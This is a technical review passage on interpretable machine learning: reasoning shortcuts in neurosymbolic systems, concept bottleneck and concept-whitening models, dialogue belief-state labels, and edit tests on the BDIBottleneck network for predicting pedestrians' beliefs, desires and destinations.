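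A simpler test is to swap two meanings at a time and check that each swap breaks a rule. Every shortcut-free system passes this test if its outputs and concepts match one to one, but some systems with shortcuts pass it too. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs that should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each output to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Any single swap breaks a rule, but the outputs could also mean 1, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1, without breaking any.

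A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can always do it quickly. In practice, the program, which stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000, took about half a second or less on each of eight standard tasks. The researchers also tried a greedy repair, which repeatedly finds a shortcut and rules it out by fixing the meaning of one output.

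| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if meanings must be one-to-one | Outputs fixed by the greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
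| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with 16 pairs of digits, 36 maps fit, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues had worked out 49 fitting maps by hand, but their equations have 36 solutions.

For BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labelling. Choosing which outputs to fix at random never succeeded on BDD-OIA within 100 rounds, but succeeded on CLE4EVR in 80% of runs. No method repaired SDD-OIA. These results probably make the rules look weaker than they are, because the researchers used only two to eight made-up examples for each of the four tasks without digits. The full training data could rule out many more shortcuts.

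Takemura and colleagues also calculate how many labels are needed to identify the correct map. With k shortcuts and r possible meanings, the minimum is log_r(k + 1), rounded up. Labelling every output on which the fitting maps disagree is always enough. For example, suppose four images show the digits 0 to 3, once each, and we know only that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight assignments fit, of which seven are shortcuts. The minimum is log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and two labels are enough if one is for an outer image and the other is for a middle image.

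The check is much easier for a pipeline that reads one intent at a time from a fixed list of places. For each goal, a program can run A* from every recorded position and list the resulting actions. If the recordings include every goal at every position, and the network reads goals the same way everywhere, then two goals are interchangeable only if their lists are identical. Two victims side by side in a distant room would have the same list unless some recordings came from inside the room. The designer could then collect recordings from inside the room, label the victims, or treat the room as a single goal.

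### Changing how the rules train the network

Some rules also let a network avoid learning a concept. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed the labels from every 6 in a set of digits and added the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Similarly, a pipeline could satisfy the rule "if the player intends to reach a victim, she believes the victim is there" by never outputting a victim as the intent.

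Their remedy turns the rules into a matrix in which each column stands for one definite statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or for its negation. When a prediction breaks a rule, the gradient goes directly to the outputs behind that statement. This is meant to stop networks from satisfying rules by spreading small probabilities over many concepts. The method recognised 92.3% of the unlabelled 6s. An existing system called DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%, and the other five logic-based methods recognised between 0% and 7.8%. When the unlabelled digit was 9, the new method recognised only 65.6%, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%.

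Takemura and Inoue then tested shortcuts like those in the corridor, using MNIST-Half, a task with only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They added more sums in stages and measured how many digits each method read correctly. NeurASP, an older system that uses a logic solver, appears twice because they wrote its rules in two ways.

| Sums in the training data | New method | NeurASP, digit pairs spelled out | NeurASP, general addition rule | DeepProbLog |
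|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.2% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Plus all three | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test images are 0s and 1s, so the scores in the first row are what we would expect from networks that classify those two digits correctly and get every 2, 3 and 4 wrong. Both shortcuts in this task have that effect. Adding 0 + 2 removes them in theory, since it fixes the meaning of 2 and the other sums then fix 3 and 4. But the new method needed all three extra sums to get nearly everything right, and DeepProbLog never improved.

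The new method's rules also contain more information than a general rule for addition. For a sum of 5, they accept only a 2 followed by a 3, which amounts to labelling both images. This should have excluded the shortcuts from the start, so it is unclear why the method did so badly with the original four sums. NeurASP shows most clearly how much the wording of the rules matters. With 0 + 2 added, it scored 41.1% with the general rule and 97.4% with the digit pairs spelled out.

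## Supervising the middle stages with labels and named concepts

When rules leave an output with several possible meanings, the most direct way to exclude the wrong ones is auxiliary supervision, which trains the output on its own labels as well as on the final error. A person can label a concept like "red light" by looking at the picture. Beliefs and intents aren't visible, so outside a simulator their labels record something observable that usually accompanies the mental state.

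### Where the labels come from

| Source | Example | What the label records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Which places a simulated pedestrian thinks are closed | The belief itself | Real people may think differently |
| Experimental condition | Whether the experimenters explained the beeps | What they told the player | She may have misunderstood or forgotten it |
| Later behaviour | The next place the player reached | Where she ended up | She may have changed her mind on the way |
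| Annotators | What a user wants from a booking system | What the annotator thinks the user meant | Annotators disagree |
| Proxy | A victim on the player's screen | What she could see | She may not have noticed it |

The rescue game provides three of these: conditions, later behaviour and proxies. Before each mission, the experimenters withheld some of the instructions from some players. One group didn't know the points and rescue times for each type of victim or what the beeps meant, another knew only the points and times, and the third knew both. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* uses these conditions as the correct answers when testing whether software can infer what a player knows. But conditions cover only the beliefs that experimenters chose to manipulate, and no condition in this game corresponds to "thinks the kitchen is clear".

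### Belief labels in dialogue systems

Human labels are most plentiful for task-oriented dialogue systems, which help people with tasks such as booking a table. Their "belief state" is the system's estimate of what the user wants. It assigns a probability to each possible value of a "slot", such as the price range.

*A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke et al., 2016) describes a system that finds restaurants in Cambridge. It has a belief tracker for each slot. Some trackers cover the user's requirements, such as the type of food, and others the details she has asked for, such as a phone number. An "intent network" turns her latest sentence into a vector. The system searches a database for restaurants that match the most probable requirements, and another network combines the search result, the beliefs and the intent vector to produce a reply.

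The labels came from conversations in which online workers played both the user and the system. The workers playing the system, called wizards, had to enter the user's requirements in a form to search the database, so they labelled the conversation as part of the job. Wen and colleagues collected about 680 dialogues in three days for roughly $400.

They trained the trackers on these labels first, then froze them and trained everything else on the wizards' replies. Freezing prevents later training from changing what the beliefs mean. The trackers' F1 scores were about 98% for requirements and 96% for requested details. The intent network had no labels of its own, so its vector has no predefined meaning.

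Wen and colleagues also tried removing the trackers for requested details, so that only the intent vector could convey them. The system found a suitable restaurant in 89.7% of dialogues, up from 86.3% with the trackers, but the share in which it also answered all the user's questions fell from 75.2% to 30.6%. The researchers suggest that more data might have helped, so the result mainly shows how useful labels are when data are scarce.

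### How often the labels were wrong

MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 dialogues about hotels, trains, taxis and similar services, used the same wizard method on a larger scale. Researchers spent years correcting its labels. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) changed over 32% of the state labels, across 40% of the turns. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) changed the states for another 17.3% of user utterances, mostly by listing all the ways a user had phrased the same value. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) started again from version 2.1 and corrected only the validation and test sets, where it changed 41% of the turns, in 65% of the dialogues.

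Individual entries were much more reliable than whole states. Ye and colleagues left 97.9% of slot values unchanged. But each state has 30 slots, most of them empty, and a single mistake makes the whole state wrong. An error rate of 2.1% per slot averages 0.63 errors per turn. A belief grid with hundreds of cells would have the same problem if people labeled it by hand.

Many of the errors were plain mistakes, such as recording a value one turn late or entering "Thursday" as a departure time. In other cases, the correct label was unclear. A user who says the hotel doesn't need internet may want a hotel without it, or may not care. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) attributes inconsistent labels to annotators' different interpretations, which arise even when they try to follow the same rules.

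Wrong labels also distort the evaluation of models. Ye and colleagues tested eight trackers on the old and new labels, keeping the training labels the same. With the new labels, the share of turns in which a tracker got every slot right rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, and the best tracker went from 56.4% to 73.6%. The trackers had often been right where the old labels were wrong. But all five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested did worse on version 2.1 than on the original, perhaps partly because the new version had more "don't care" labels, which are hard to predict.

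These annotators had an easier job than someone labelling the beliefs of a silent player, because dialogue labels mostly record what the user has said. If a user asks for a restaurant that doesn't exist, the correct label is still that restaurant. An annotator watching a rescue mission would have to guess from the player's movements alone whether the player thinks the kitchen is clear, and would probably make more mistakes.

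### Doing without some of the labels

Written rules can replace some missing labels. Altszyler, Brusco and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-shot Multi-Domain Dialog State Tracking Using Descriptive Rules*, deleted every price-range label from the MultiWOZ training data and added a penalty for breaking any of twelve rules. One rule was that if the user mentions "expensive" and "hotel", the hotel's price range should be "expensive". With a moderate penalty, the tracker reached an F1 score of about 0.5 for price ranges and did not get significantly worse at the other slots, where the original tracker scored about 0.8. A penalty ten times as large lowered the scores for the other slots by 29%. Price is an easy case because users tend to name it, whereas few words or movements signal a false belief so directly.

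Madan, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models*, trained a dialog system without labels. The system chooses one numbered state at each turn, and its reply depends only on that state, so training can't make the state irrelevant. But someone still has to read the typical replies for each state to decide what it means, and the state may describe the reply better than it describes the user's goal.

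### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, study networks in which everything the last stage receives has a name and a label. One function, g, predicts a list of concepts from the input x, and another, f, predicts the final answer from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

They compare three ways of training the two functions:

- **Independent:** train g on the concept labels, and train f on the true concepts.
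- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the concepts that g predicts.
- **Joint:** train both at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

A small λ lets training change the concepts to suit the final answer, while a large λ keeps them close to their labels.

The bottleneck's effect on accuracy varied by task. When grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, the joint version used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. When identifying 200 bird species, the joint version used 112 attributes and was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

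A third design for the bird task used the concept labels without a bottleneck. The network predicted the attributes as a side task, separately from the species, so changing a predicted attribute by hand would not affect the predicted species. The error rate still fell to 16.2%. Concept labels can therefore improve accuracy even when the network does not use the named concepts to produce its answer.

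A bottleneck doesn't always make the names matter either. Many recent versions avoid human labels by having a language model suggest concepts and a vision-language model score how well each one fits an image. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if both stages are linear, they combine into a single linear map:

W_f × (W_c × h) = W × h,

where h is the network's description of the image, W_c turns it into concepts and W_f turns the concepts into an answer. Training can then reach much the same answers whatever the concepts are. Such models got over 85% of images right in a 100-category task with random strings of letters as their "concepts". Tapli and colleagues prevent the two maps from merging by adding a nonlinear step.

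### Concept whitening

Oguntola and colleagues used a looser method called concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed for image networks. It keeps the whole hidden layer and lines up some of its axes with named concepts. The layer's output is a list of numbers z, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per number. The method has four steps:

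1. Centre the data by subtracting the average output μ.
2. Decorrelate the numbers by multiplying by a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The covariance matrix Σ records how the numbers vary together. Afterwards, each number has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. The new output is ẑ = QᵀW(z − μ). Choose Q so that examples of concept j have the highest possible average value on axis j, added up over all the concepts.
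4. Alternate between training the rest of the network on its task with Q fixed, and adjusting Q on the concept examples with everything else fixed.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. After centring, examples with a victim in view average (1, 0.5), and examples with a door in view average (0.5, 1). These directions are only 37° apart. The decorrelating matrix is

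W = [1.49, −0.75; −0.75, 1.49],

which moves the averages to (1.12, 0) and (0, 1.12), at right angles to each other. If the designer wants "door" on the first axis and "victim" on the second, Q swaps the axes.

The rotation is needed because of relabelling. Decorrelated data stay decorrelated under any rotation, so the second step leaves infinitely many equally good sets of axes. We use the labelled examples to choose one.

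Chen and colleagues added whitening to four networks that recognise types of scene, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In one of them, the average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts was about 0.74 without whitening and 0.05 with it. Training the same axes on concept labels without whitening left the similarity at about 0.74, so the labels alone did not separate the concepts.

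An aligned axis can still represent something simpler than the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues whitened a layer near the input, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. Later layers also still receive all the unnamed axes, so whitening doesn't create a bottleneck. In Oguntola and colleagues' intent stage, some connections skip the whitened layer.

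### When concepts overlap

Whitening allows two concepts to appear in the same example, but its axes are uncorrelated across the dataset, so they can match the concepts exactly only if the concepts are uncorrelated too. The rescue game breaks this condition because critically injured victims die five minutes into the ten-minute mission. Suppose such a victim is in view 20% of the time in the first half and never in the second. "Critical victim in view" and "first half" then have a correlation of 0.33, so at least one of their whitened axes must differ from its concept.

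The rotation spreads the mismatch across the axes. If the average examples of two concepts point 60° apart after decorrelation, the best Q puts each axis 15° away from its own concept and 75° from the other. An example of one concept then activates the other's axis at about a quarter of full strength. A reader could mistake this for weak evidence that the second concept is present.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each broad topic its own group of axes, which may correlate within the group but not with axes in other groups. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds a constraint that preserves the relation between a general concept and its subtypes.

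Methods that look for concepts in an already trained network have a similar problem. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that principal component analysis, a standard way of finding uncorrelated directions in data, can recover the true concepts only if they are uncorrelated and lie at right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a penalty to push concept directions towards right angles, but warns that too strong a penalty will probably produce directions that no longer match the concepts. Whitening is still used despite this limit, for example in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025).

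### The Minecraft results

Oguntola and colleagues had recordings of 75 missions by human players in Minecraft, a video game made of blocks. They held out 20% of the recordings, or 15 missions, for testing. The model's most frequent prediction between one visited place and the next counted as its answer. They defined ten concepts:

| Group | Concepts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| View | Door or opening in view; non-critical victim in view; critical victim in view | Recording |
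| Time | 0–3 minutes; 3–5 minutes; 5–8 minutes; over 8 minutes | Mission timer |
| Knowledge | Neither points and times nor beeps; points and times only; both | Experimental condition |

Some whitened networks were trained from scratch, and others by transfer, starting from the weights of the trained ordinary network. The table shows how often each network predicted the right place.

| Concepts | From scratch | With transfer |
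|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 73.0% | – |
| View | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and time | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, time and knowledge | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Oguntola and colleagues conclude that shaping the hidden layer to match their concepts improved the predictions, and that interpretability can raise accuracy "under the right conditions". The full set of concepts came with a gain of 11 points, but the experiment does not establish what caused it.

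Part of the gain could be due to chance. The paper gives no error ranges or results from repeated training runs, and predictions about the same player are not independent. If the gain varied between the 15 test missions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±11 points, a margin as large as the gain itself. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be about ±5.5 points, and the gain would be convincing.

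The gain also depended heavily on which concepts the network had. Whitening with only the view concepts lowered performance by 32 points, and a network trained from scratch with the time concepts added was still 4 points below the ordinary one. With transfer, the network with view and time concepts scored 5 points above the ordinary one, so some improvement was possible without the knowledge concepts. But transfer presumably also gave the network extra training, and the paper doesn't compare the result with an ordinary network trained for equally long.

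The knowledge labels differ from the others because they add information from outside the recordings. The ordinary network was trained without this information, so the two networks differ in both the structure of the hidden layer and the information available for training. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary network to predict the same labels as a side task. In the bird experiment, this side task improved accuracy without making the answer depend on the concepts.

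How the labels helped is also unclear. In the method of Chen and colleagues, concept labels change only the rotation Q, which a later layer can learn to undo. The labels therefore shouldn't change which predictions the network can make, only which ones it learns to make, so it is surprising that the concept sets differ so much. Chen and colleagues also used three concepts at a time in their accuracy tests, and lost less than a point of accuracy. Repeating the training with different starting weights would show whether the 41.2% came from a failed run.

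At test time, the network gets no knowledge labels and has to recognise the player's condition from her belief grid. Oguntola and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds with new players, or whether the examples used to set Q came only from the training missions. If the three conditions were roughly equally common, each had only about 20 training missions, and the network may have learned the habits of the players in them instead of signs of what they knew. This matters because the model is meant to identify players who need the beep explained.

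### What the concept activations explain

Oguntola and colleagues measure how important a concept was to a prediction by its activation, which is the value on that concept's axis. The average activations look sensible. When the model predicts that a player is heading for a non-critical victim, the most active concept is "non-critical victim in view". When it predicts a critical victim, the concepts for times after five minutes have zero activation, which fits the rule that these victims have died by then.

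They also trained two simple classifiers to tell from the ten activations whether the model had predicted a non-critical victim, a critical victim or an opening. A decision tree was right 93.0% of the time and a support vector machine 92.0%. The activations therefore contain a lot of information about the type of place the model predicts, though not necessarily about which place it is. The paper doesn't report how common each type was, so we can't tell how well a classifier would do by always choosing the most common one.

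Neither result shows that the model used the concepts. The victim axis could activate when a victim is in view, and the classifiers would score just as well, even if the prediction came through the unnamed axes or the connections that skip the layer. Chen and colleagues measured an axis's importance more directly, by shuffling its values between examples and checking how much the error grew. Oguntola and colleagues propose changing a concept's activation in future work to see whether the predicted intent changes.

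## Making the prediction depend on the stated beliefs and desires

An edit test is a direct way to find out whether a system uses a named intermediate output. A researcher changes that output by hand, keeps the other inputs to the later stages fixed, reruns those stages, and checks whether the final output changes as the name implies. For example, if we mark a café as closed in the belief that a model attributes to a pedestrian, the model should stop predicting that she will go there.

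Edit tests work best with a bottleneck, a design in which later stages receive only the named intermediate outputs, because no information can bypass those outputs and counteract the edit. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts in their knee X-ray grading network with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when training had given the concept labels little weight, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. They also warn that researchers can't cleanly edit a concept if the last stage also receives the X-ray, because that stage may infer the same concept from the image. Edits show only how the model responds, so deleting "bone spur" shows what grade the network would then give, but not whether removing the spur would help the patient.

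### How BDIBottleneck works

Doering and colleagues designed a network called BDIBottleneck so that they could edit both desires and beliefs. Each of the 24 places in their simulation is for one of six activities: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising or resting at home. Each pedestrian chooses a place and takes a nearly shortest route to it. The training data contain 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians, with eight patterns of belief. In one pattern, the pedestrian believes that every place is open, and in the others she wrongly believes that three to five places are closed. In one of these, she believes that three of the four food places are closed, so she has to go to the fourth when she wants food.

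The network receives three kinds of input about a pedestrian. A separate encoder turns each kind into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers.

- **Ten past journeys** show her habits. The desire head, a single layer, turns their embedding into a probability for each place, and these add up to 1.
- **Five recent journeys** show what she has been doing lately. The belief head combines their embedding with the one for her habits, and gives each place a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open).
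- **The current path** shows where she has walked so far on this journey.

The goal head then predicts her destination:

p(goal) = f(d, b, e),

where d is the predicted desires, b is the predicted beliefs and e is the embedding of the current path. It receives 24 + 24 + 64 = 112 numbers. Her past and recent journeys can affect the prediction only through the 48 numbers in d and b.

The belief head infers a pedestrian's beliefs from changes in her habits. If she often went to a café but has stopped going, she may think it has closed. Unlike the belief stage m, BDIBottleneck has no record of what the pedestrian saw, and it infers her beliefs only once per journey.

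Training minimises

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 × L_belief.

The first term is the negative log of the predicted probability of the true destination. The second is the KL divergence between her true preferences and the predicted ones. The third is the average log error over the 24 belief entries, with closed entries counting five times as much as open ones because they are rare. Each closed entry therefore has a weight of 5 × 5/24 ≈ 1.04, about the same as the destination, and each open entry has a weight of 0.21.

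Because of this weighting, the belief outputs can't be read directly as probabilities. If the true probability that the pedestrian thinks a place is open is p, the output that minimises the weighted error is p / (p + 5(1 − p)). On average 13.5% of entries are closed, so a place for which the network has no evidence should get 0.865 / (0.865 + 5 × 0.135) = 0.56, not 0.865. A reader who took 0.56 as a probability would think the pedestrian far more doubtful than the evidence suggests.

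### The control with the same labels

Unlike an ordinary network, BDIBottleneck is trained with belief and desire labels and has a bottleneck. If it predicts destinations better, either the labels or the bottleneck could be the reason. Isolating the bottleneck's effect therefore requires a comparison with a network that has the same labels but no bottleneck.

Doering and colleagues built this control, AuxContext, with the same encoders, desire head, belief head, error formula and training settings. Its goal head receives the three embeddings directly, so editing its predicted beliefs would not change its goal prediction. The table shows how often each network's top choice was the true destination, given the full paths of pedestrians whose belief patterns never appeared in training.

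| Network | Input to the goal head | Belief and desire labels | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | Current path | No | 42.50% | 43.82% |
| Context | Three embeddings | No | 41.25% | 41.53% |
| AuxContext | Three embeddings | Yes | 43.61% | 44.86% |
| BDIBottleneck | Desires, beliefs and current path | Yes | 51.87% | 55.90% |

Adding the labels raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and adding the bottleneck raised it by another 8 to 11. The bottleneck may help because a network that represents a pedestrian's history with only 48 numbers has less room to memorise the 15 people in the training data. An inverse planner that had been given the rule for choosing routes was right about 94% of the time, far more often than any of the four networks. Halfway along the path, however, BDIBottleneck was about as accurate as the planner.

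BDIBottleneck's advantage over AuxContext may not be reliable. Doering and colleagues report no significance test for it, and it reversed when they trained both networks five times and tested them on familiar belief patterns. AuxContext averaged 25.3% and BDIBottleneck 19.6%, although BDIBottleneck had led on the same kind of data in the main experiment. They do not explain why the two experiments differ. When they gave the pedestrians more false beliefs, the two networks were almost equal, at 30.2% and 30.5%. They conclude that the bottleneck's distinctive benefit is that people can edit the beliefs and desires, not better prediction.

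### How accurate the beliefs are

The predicted beliefs match the true ones for 76.1% of entries, which is worse than the 86.5% that a model would get by always answering "open". This is because the weighting makes the network answer "closed" whenever the probability of "closed" is above one in six. The F1 score for closed entries, which is more informative, was 33.3% on the validation data, so the network either missed at least two-thirds of the false beliefs or was wrong at least two-thirds of the time when it reported one. On the test data the score was about 39%. Doering and colleagues compare this score with the 0% that a model would get by always answering "open", but always answering "closed" would score 24%.

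The score had reached 40.4% early in training and then fell as the network got better at predicting destinations. Joint training allows this, and the researchers also chose which version of the network to keep by its accuracy on destinations. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem in their restaurant system by freezing the belief trackers before training the rest of the system.

False beliefs are also hard to infer from so few journeys. Suppose a pedestrian normally makes 10% of her journeys to a certain café, and none of her five recent journeys went there. Even if she thinks it is open, this will happen 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she thinks it is closed rises only from 13.5% to

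0.135 / (0.135 + 0.865 × 0.59) = 21%.

For a favourite café that gets 40% of her journeys, the same absence would raise it to 67%.

To test whether the shortage of closed entries caused the low F1 score, Doering and colleagues added belief patterns with up to 12 closed places, which raised the share of closed entries to 29.8%. The F1 score rose to 52%, and they interpret this as evidence that the low score was mostly due to the data. But always answering "closed" would now score 46%, so the network's margin over that guess shrank from 15 points to 6. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.300 to 0.462, but the score expected from random guessing equals the share of closed entries, so both values are about 0.16 above chance. Adding more false beliefs therefore raised the scores without clearly making the network better at detecting false beliefs.

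### Editing the desires and beliefs

Doering and colleagues made their edits after the network had received half of the current path. For desires, they replaced a pedestrian's predicted preferences with those of someone who wanted a different category of place. In one version, the new preferences were the average prediction for journeys in that category. In the other, each of the category's four places got 25% and all other places got zero. For beliefs, they marked the true destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. They tested this only on journeys to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places.

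| Edit | Outcome | Familiar pedestrians | New pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires set to the average for another category | Probability of that category | +15 points | +14 points |
| Desires set to only the four places in another category | Probability of that category | +34 points | +33 points |
| Destination marked closed | Probability of the destination | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Destination marked closed | Combined probability of the other three places | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |

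The desire edits had large effects in the right direction, but even these were smaller than the desires' names imply. If a pedestrian wants only food, the probability that they are going to a food place should rise to 100%. Before the edit, the five other categories had probabilities averaging at most 20%, since their total could not exceed 100%. The correct rise therefore averages at least 80 points, more than twice the observed rise.

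The belief edits had much smaller effects, lowering the destination's probability by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulator walks to a place she believes is closed. In a related test on newly simulated journeys, the network gave the true destination an average probability of 7 to 9% at the halfway point, which suggests, roughly, that the edits left most of the probability in place.

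The fall on familiar pedestrians might also be due to chance. Journeys by the same person resemble each other, so the 206 journeys in this test are not independent. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 15 pedestrians before testing, the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For new pedestrians it was 0.0006, so the effect there, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

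A larger analysis, which covered journeys to any destination and combined the results of several training runs, was less favourable. When the data contained the usual small number of false beliefs, marking the destination as closed raised its probability by 0.1 to 0.2 points. With more false beliefs, it lowered the probability by about 1 point.

Other tests also suggest that the goal head makes little use of the beliefs. Removing the belief head and retraining the network changed accuracy by less than one point, whereas removing the desire head lowered it substantially. Setting every belief to "open" changed the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.024, about the same as changing a forecast from 50–50 to 61–39. Shuffling the beliefs changed them by only 0.002, about the same as a change from 50–50 to 53–47. The goal head may therefore respond more to how high the belief numbers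 are overall than to which places are closed.

Inspecting only the network's weights would lead a reader to overestimate how much the beliefs matter. By a standard measure of overall size, the weights that connect the beliefs to the goal head are about two-thirds as large as those for the desires.

The task partly explains this, since a pedestrian has on average only 3.25 closed places out of 24, and for most journeys they don't affect where she goes. Doering and colleagues argue that the near-equal accuracy without beliefs isn't a weakness, because the belief output is meant to let people ask "what if she thought this place was closed?" That defence holds only if the answers are good, and they can't be very informative if the belief output has little effect on the prediction.

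### Comparing the answers with the simulator

An edit at the halfway point leaves the first half of the path unchanged. A pedestrian who had thought from the start that the café was closed would probably have set off in another direction, so the edited prediction doesn't describe what she would have done. Doering and colleagues therefore also made each edit to the simulated pedestrian, let the simulator choose her destination again, and compared that destination with the network's top choice after the same edit.

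The network's top prediction matched the simulator's choice in 6 to 22% of cases, against about 4% for a random guess among 24 places. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33 to 47% of cases, against 21% for random guesses. Desire edits did best when the data contained many false beliefs, while belief edits produced exact matches in only 6 to 9% of cases.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because the simulator chooses destinations at random, weighted by the pedestrian's preferences. But if she still wants the same category after a belief edit, only its other three places remain. Given the category, always predicting her favourite of the three would be right at least a third of the time, so randomness alone doesn't explain the low score. Doering and colleagues describe the results as controlled consistency and do not claim that the network can predict what people would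 do in general.

### The path as a side channel

BDIBottleneck is only a partial bottleneck. Information about earlier journeys must pass through the named outputs, but the current path reaches the goal head directly. The path embedding is therefore a side channel, a route by which information reaches the final output without passing through the stated beliefs and desires. The path is also a strong predictor on its own, since the path-only network was right 42.50% of the time, compared with 51.87% for the full network.

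Removing the path would be a mistake, because desires and beliefs don't determine where someone is going today. A person who likes both food and exercise may be on her way to either. Designers need to know how much the goal head relies on the path when the named outputs could have been enough to predict the goal.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring this kind of reliance by replacing the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the predicted answer stays the same. Image networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on a task where the named concepts contained all the information needed. Penalizing disagreement between the two predictions reduced this reliance and made the networks respond more to edits. The same measurement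 on BDIBottleneck would need careful interpretation, since the answer should sometimes change when the path is missing.

A side channel can also make an edit misleading. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study networks whose last stage receives named concepts and an unnamed "residual". The last stage learns to combine the residual with the network's predicted concepts, including their usual mistakes. Correcting a concept while the residual stays fixed can produce a combination that was rare in training, and the answer can get worse. In their tests, this was more common when the list of concepts omitted more of the relevant information.

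The belief edits in BDIBottleneck create such a combination by pairing a path that leads towards a café with a belief that the café is closed. This could weaken or reverse the response even if the belief output meant exactly what its name suggests, but it is probably not the whole explanation. When the network had received only a quarter of the path, which reveals little about the destination, marking the destination as closed still lowered its probability by only 2.0 to 2.3 points.

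Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how they trained a network that identifies birds from 50 concepts. They first trained its last stage to answer well when all the concepts were correct. Correcting every concept then no longer made the answers worse on average, but in 91.2% of the random orders in which they corrected the concepts, the answer was still worse at some step than with no corrections. They then added a penalty whenever one more correction raised the error. This lowered the share to 51.4% and accuracy from 78.21% to 78.11%. The method requires the true concepts during training, which the pedestrian simulator could supply.

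A simpler option is to switch off the side channel at random during training, so that the last stage can't always rely on it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that switching it off more often made predictions depend more on the concepts. For BDIBottleneck, this would mean sometimes hiding the current path, so that the goal head has to predict from desires and beliefs alone, although it wouldn't make the beliefs more accurate.

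Testing both correct and incorrect edits would help to show whether such changes had worked. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that the less a network bypasses its named concepts, the more correct edits should help it and incorrect edits should hurt it. Replacing the predicted beliefs with the true ones should therefore improve BDIBottleneck's predictions, and substituting another pedestrian's beliefs should make its predictions worse. A strong response to these edits still wouldn't prove that the output contains only the named belief. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit that predicts a concept can also carry other information, and an edit changes both.

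### Moving to real people

Recordings of real people lack the belief and desire labels that BDIBottleneck needs, so Doering and colleagues suggest using proxies. For desires, researchers could group the places someone has visited by location and type of activity, since going to a place reveals some preference for it.

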